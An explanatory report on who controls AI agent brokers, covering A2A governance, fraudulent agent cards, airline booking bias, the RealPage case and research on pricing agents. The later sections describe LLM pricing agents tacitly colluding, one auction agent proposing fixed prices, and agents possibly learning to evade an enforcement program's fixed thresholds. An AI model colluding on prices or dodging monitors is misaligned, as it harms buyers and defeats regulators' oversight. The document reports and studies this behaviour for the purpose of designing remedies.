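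### An arbiter that steps in only for conflicts

Most bookings need neither an auction nor an exchange, because only one person wants the appointment. That is the reasoning behind AWS's advice to use an arbiter only when agents report a conflict. AWS suggests a different kind of rule for each kind of conflict:

- When agents want the same resource, the arbiter follows an order of priority.
- When their decisions contradict each other, it compares how confident they are.
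- When an action has broken a limit, it tells the agents how to undo it.

AWS recommends storing these rules separately from the arbiter's software so that staff can correct a bad rule immediately. Staff should also track which agents and resources conflict most often, because their coordination most needs a redesign.

A central arbiter could work well inside a clinic. Suppose one agent takes bookings by telephone and another takes them through A2A, and both are about to promise 16:30 on Friday to different patients. The arbiter gives the appointment to the patient with the higher medical priority, and if the two are equal, it asks the receptionist.

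The same arrangement would be harder to use between companies. A rival's agent could claim to be certain every time. The companies would also have to agree on who runs the arbiter, and that operator may have interests of its own.

### Who governs A2A and who uses it

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. The anonymous A2A Protocol Guide names eight companies on the steering committee formed at that time: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded as a fund under the Linux Foundation. MCP had moved there in December 2025. A2A Protocol's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), argues that neutral governance protects the standard from control by a single vendor.

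The foundation maintains the specification but does not oversee the agents that use it. Anyone can publish an agent card without permission, whereas a drone service provider needs the FAA's acceptance before it can join the shared system.

The A2A project reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, AWS and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

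Actual use is harder to measure and may be much lower. Rijo reported in the advertising trade site PPC Land in November 2026 that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. In advertising, the reference agents from the standards body IAB Tech Lab rely mainly on MCP and use A2A for conversational queries. The anonymous field guide theorydelta found about 15 agents in a public directory in mid-2026, and found independent confirmation of only one working agent card at the standard address. That count leaves out agents that companies connect privately, which may be the majority.

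### False clinics and false patients

If Ana's assistant knows the clinic's website, it can fetch the card from there. To find any clinic with an open appointment, it needs a directory. The A2A Protocol's *agent discovery* page allows for public marketplaces and company catalogues of agents but defines no standard way to search them. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, notes that agents may also look for others during a task. They may then find agents that nobody has vetted.

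A fraudster could publish a card for a clinic that doesn't exist and collect deposits and medical details. Version 1.0 of A2A supports signed cards, but a signature shows only that someone with a certain key signed the card, not that they run a clinic. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) treats signed cards as the answer to impersonation. Theorydelta objects that A2A doesn't define whose keys an agent should trust.

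Even a genuine provider can exaggerate, because it writes the list of skills on its own card. Other agents read that list when they decide where to send work, and Ghumare compares part of it to advertising copy. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists checking cards at scale as an unsolved problem.

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that the supplier of each skill or tool sign a statement that the agent has it. It would also let an agent delegate only part of its own permissions. If Ana lets her assistant book appointments and read her insurance details, the assistant could let a second agent book appointments without seeing the insurance details.

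False customers affect allocation as well as security. If every assistant gets 100 credits and Ben registers three, he has 300 to Ana's 100. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested a layered control system in which one layer allocated resources fairly. When that layer was removed, an attacker using false identities took 66 per cent of the resources. The system passed all its fairness and identity tests with every layer in place, though the researchers wrote both the system and the attacks.

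A2A's login methods can show which account sent a request, but not how many accounts one person has. The clinic can get around this because it knows its registered patients and can limit each to one request. A public marketplace would have to ask its users for proof of identity, which some would rather not give to a booking site.

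## Who controls the broker: airline bookings, rent software and pricing agents

A captured broker can favour its owner over the other companies that use it, as airline reservation systems did in the early 1980s. It can also help all those companies at the expense of their customers. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of doing this for landlords.

### Airline reservation screens

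In 1976 American Airlines began installing terminals for its reservation system, Sabre, in travel agencies, and United did the same with its own, Apollo. A travel agent typed in two cities and a date, and the system listed flights from many airlines, one screen at a time. By most estimates, agents made between 70 and 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen.

The airlines that owned the booking systems wrote the programs that ordered the flight lists, and they favoured their own flights. Suppose a system scores each flight by how many minutes it leaves before or after the requested time, adds 60 to the score of every flight by another airline, and lists the lowest scores first. If a customer wants to leave at 9:00, a rival's 9:10 flight scores 70 and the owner's 10:00 flight scores 60, so the less convenient flight comes first. Robert Crandall, president of American Airlines, told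 Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the airline's system.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules for systems that airlines owned:

- The main display could not use an airline's identity to rank its flights.
- A system had to charge every airline the same fee for the same service.
- If a system gave its owner data on bookings, it had to offer other airlines the same data.
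- An owner could not require a travel agency to use only its system, and contracts could last no more than five years.

The rules ended the crudest bias, but the owners, who could no longer charge a particular rival more, began charging every airline a high fee. If the fee is $2 a booking, the owner pays it to its own subsidiary and loses nothing, while a rival pays it to a competitor. In 1988 the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the board, found that fees were well above the cost of the service.

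Owners could also choose ranking criteria that favored their own networks without naming any airline. Ranking trips lower when they involve a change of airline is often good for passengers, but it also helps an airline with a large hub. Agencies found it hard to switch systems because some contracts required a minimum number of bookings. The department banned those clauses in 1992 and let agencies connect their own equipment to more than one system.

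The last of the rules, including the ban on biased displays, expired in July 2004. By then US airlines had sold their stakes in the booking systems, so the systems no longer had owners whose flights they could favour. Airlines also depended less on the systems because they could sell tickets on their own websites.

Independence from airlines did not make the booking systems neutral, however. In January 2011 Sabre, which had been separate from American for more than a decade, made American's flights harder to find on its screens. American was trying to bypass Sabre by connecting to travel agencies directly. Although Sabre no longer had flights of its own to promote, it stood to lose fees if American succeeded. American sued, and the companies later settled.

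### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage does not compete with the landlords who buy its software. According to the Justice Department's complaint, the software worked like this:

1. Landlords gave RealPage confidential data from their leases, including the rent tenants actually paid, the length of each lease, and how many flats were empty or soon would be.
2. The software combined each landlord's data with data from competing buildings to estimate demand.
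3. Every day it recommended a rent for each type of flat.
4. The landlord accepted the recommendation or set a different rent. RealPage made accepting easier, with a setting that accepted automatically and advisers who discussed objections with the landlord's staff.

Data on the rents tenants actually pay is valuable because advertised rents can mislead. Suppose a building advertises a flat at $2,040 a month but gives tenants one month free on a one-year lease, so they pay an average of $1,870. A competing landlord who suspects such discounts may cut rents to avoid losing tenants. Software that has both landlords' leases can show whether the discount exists and whether the other building is nearly full, so the landlord can avoid an unnecessary cut that would have benefited tenants.

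The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in North Carolina in August 2024. They argued that landlords who should have been competing gave their data to RealPage, knowing that others did the same, and then used its recommendations to align their rents without needing to speak to each other. The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, of which it had about 80 per cent. Each new customer gave it more data, which made it harder for smaller companies to match its product.

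RealPage denied breaking the law. It argued that landlords set their own rents and often rejected its recommendations, that the software sometimes recommended lower rents to fill empty flats, and that a housing shortage was the real cause of high rents. The freedom to reject recommendations is a weaker defence than it seems, because a landlord who rejects one may still use it as a starting point. The shortage probably explains much of the rise in rents, but shared data could still have raised them further.

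In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Its main terms are:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents.
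- A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies.

RealPage has argued that this settlement leaves nothing for the states to pursue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court in North Carolina to reject that argument.

Renters had filed their own suits from late 2022 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Landlords have also settled with governments. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two landlords agreed to pay $9.3 million in the District of Columbia's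 case (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*). These settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents or by how much.

### High prices without a broker

The federal settlement stops RealPage from passing one competitor's current data to another through its recommendations. But pricing programs may be able to keep prices high using only public prices.

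Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the best-known early demonstration. Two simulated sellers each chose among 15 prices, over and over, using a trial-and-error method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price, given the two prices charged last time. The table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

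new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time.

Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. They still earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made compared with competing sellers. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then gradually raised it again.

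A calculation with the same demand model shows why this works. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and profits are per period, scaled to a market of 100 potential customers.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66 and B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

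Seller A gains 7.5 by cutting its price for one period. If B then charges the competitive price for one period, A earns at most 22.3 in that period, at least 11.4 less than if prices had stayed high. The cut doesn't pay unless A cares little about the future. Consistent with this, Calvano and colleagues found that when they lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' share of the extra profit fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

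The programs learned so slowly that the danger seemed remote. At the midpoint of the tested settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to stabilize. That is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 590 days at one price a minute, though prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models remove that delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer, yet prices rose above the competitive level.

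A few lines in the agents' instructions had a large effect. Agents told not to take actions that undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits, while agents told that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales charged less. The first group already had the information that lower prices bring more sales, so the sentence about sales changed the emphasis of the instructions more than the information available to the agents.

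The agents' notes partly explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such worries affected prices, the researchers reset the market to an earlier moment and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Fish and colleagues also report that high prices persisted with GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agent.

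But the strength of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Agents with the profit wording charged more than the competitive price on average, while agents with the undercutting wording charged slightly less.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

High prices can result from error as well as collusion. An agent may overprice because it misjudges demand, and a competitor could then gain by undercutting it. In a cartel, undercutting is unprofitable because the other members retaliate.

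Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for retaliation. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its competitor behaved in the copy and in the original. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a competitor that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original.

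The test revealed a difference between two sets of small language models that prices alone could not have shown. One set had trained against a rival that always copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. Paired with copies of themselves, both earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Agents from the first set ignored a 10 per cent price cut, so a seller could have gained by making one. Agents from the second set matched the cut and made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

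Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers without further training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report a stronger result for the same model, but Tran and Yu ran only a few sessions, and those were shorter.

Trading programs can also earn too much without threatening each other. Tran and Yu explain that Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two ways Q-learning traders earned too much. When prices contained little random noise, the traders deterred each other from trading aggressively. When prices were noisy, a program might place a large order, lose money through bad luck, and never try one again. If every program learns this, they all trade cautiously and share higher profits.

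In Tran and Yu's trials, Q-learning traders moved 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel. A trader would have gained by deviating, and its competitor would not have reacted. A ban on retaliation would therefore not stop such traders, but a better learning method did correct their failure to deviate.

Even a ban on programs that threaten each other might not prevent high prices where sellers respond to prices. Computer scientist Aaron Roth and colleagues showed that two pricing methods can settle near the monopoly price even though neither contains an explicit threat. "It's hard to figure out what to rule out," Roth told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

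Competition law mainly targets agreements, and the American Antitrust Institute (2025) notes that there is no consensus on whether existing US law covers collusion that algorithms learn by themselves. Explicit agreements between agents are an easier case. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents could message each other, and one proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". An investigator could read that message, but sellers that only watch each other's prices leave no such record.

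### Warnings, penalties and another seller

Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek agents: a warning in their instructions that somebody was monitoring the market, a penalty that grew the longer a seller overcharged, and an extra seller that set its prices at random around the competitive level. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Agents told to protect profit | Agents told about undercutting |
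|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty worked even though the agents weren't told about it and saw only that their profits were lower when prices stayed high. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even measured against the lower competitive price for a three-seller market. But each figure comes from only seven runs with one model. The penalty also required knowing the exact competitive price, which is possible in a simulation but rarely for a regulator.

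In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms chose how much to produce of two goods, and they colluded by each leaving one good to the other. The researchers published a set of rules and used a program to check sales data for signs of this division, so they did not need to set a correct price. A flagged firm first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and then a temporary suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

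Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent when the agents' instructions merely forbade collusion, and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. Each condition had 90 runs, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. With GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the written ban than with no rules.

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by competing and $1,300 by colluding. A fine of 35 per cent of its profit costs $455, so it deters the firm only if the chance of being caught is at least 300 ÷ 455, or about 66 per cent. If the fine takes the whole $1,300, a chance of about 23 per cent is enough.

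Enforcement was still necessary even though the rules were public. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It also checked for nearly the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing fully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to get around fixed thresholds.

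### Which shopping agents must a platform admit?

A shopping agent is a broker that is supposed to work for the buyer. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers one in its Comet browser that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. The companies' public dispute over the agent began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

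Amazon has mixed motives for wanting to exclude the agent. A faulty agent could buy the wrong thing or expose a customer's account, and Amazon would have to deal with the complaint. But Amazon also sells advertising to reach people who browse its site, and it has its own AI shopping assistant. Like an airline that owned a reservation system, Amazon controls the screen and competes with others who depend on it.

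In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon (PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had relied on computer hacking laws, but the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court considered the user to be the one accessing the site. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

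Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Perplexity can keep shopping on Amazon for its users for now. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, and the underlying lawsuit continues (Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

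The court that lifted the injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent made a preliminary ruling about hacking laws and did not decide every claim a website could bring. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. Lifting the ban also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work well with Perplexity's agent. A platform that can't exclude a rival's agent in court might still slow it down or show it less information.

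Admitting more agents gives buyers a choice of broker, but each agent can have its own conflict of interest. Its maker might accept payment from sellers or favour a partner. Sellers and platforms can also exploit predictable behaviour in an agent that has no such conflict. If the agent usually takes the first offer, as agents did in Microsoft's simulated market, a platform can steer purchases by deciding whose offer arrives first.

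### How well the remedies fit

**Neutral ranking** works best against a broker that favours its owner. An auditor could show a shopping agent the same two offers twice, with the sellers' names swapped the second time. If the agent picks the same name both times, it is biased. But this test would not catch a criterion such as the penalty for changing airlines, which favours large networks without using their names. Neutral ranking also does not prevent high fees, and it would not have helped tenants whose landlords all used RealPage.

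**Separate ownership** removes one reason for bias. Europe applies this to drones by barring the sole supplier of common airspace data from also serving drone operators. But Sabre penalised American Airlines long after the two companies had separated, and RealPage could profit from serving landlords without owning apartment buildings. Who pays a broker matters as much as who owns it, because a broker paid by sellers but not buyers has a reason to help sellers.

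**Competition between brokers** gave airlines limited help because each travel agency generally relied on one reservation system. An airline that left Sabre lost access to many of Sabre's agencies, so airlines had to stay in every major system and pay its fees. Competition could work better among shopping agents if buyers can easily use several of them and platforms admit them all.

Competition among suppliers of pricing agents is a less promising way to limit collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, firms that used models from different companies colluded about as much as firms that used the same model. Garra's extra seller was more effective because it competed for customers instead of only supplying another firm with software.

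**The right to leave** helps companies that a broker treats badly. Shorter contracts made it easier for travel agencies to switch booking systems, and airlines' own websites let them sell tickets without those systems. But the right to leave doesn't protect a tenant whose landlord earns more by using a broker, because the landlord has no reason to leave and the tenant has no contract with the broker to end.

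**Limits on pooled data** address the harm to tenants more directly. Software restricted to data at least a year old can still learn how demand changes with the seasons, but it can't show a landlord that the building next door has ten empty flats today. Such limits would not have affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, because those agents needed only public prices.

The remaining option is **audits**, backed by penalties. Reading an agent's explanations is not enough, because some open models in Tran and Yu's tests wrote about price wars but never retaliated against a cut. An auditor can learn more by copying the agents, forcing a price cut and observing the response, but would need access to the software and a realistic copy of its market. Companies have some reason to cooperate. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned that "'The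 model did it' is not compliance." An audit would also have to use each company's actual instructions, because a model may compete under one set of instructions and keep prices high under another.
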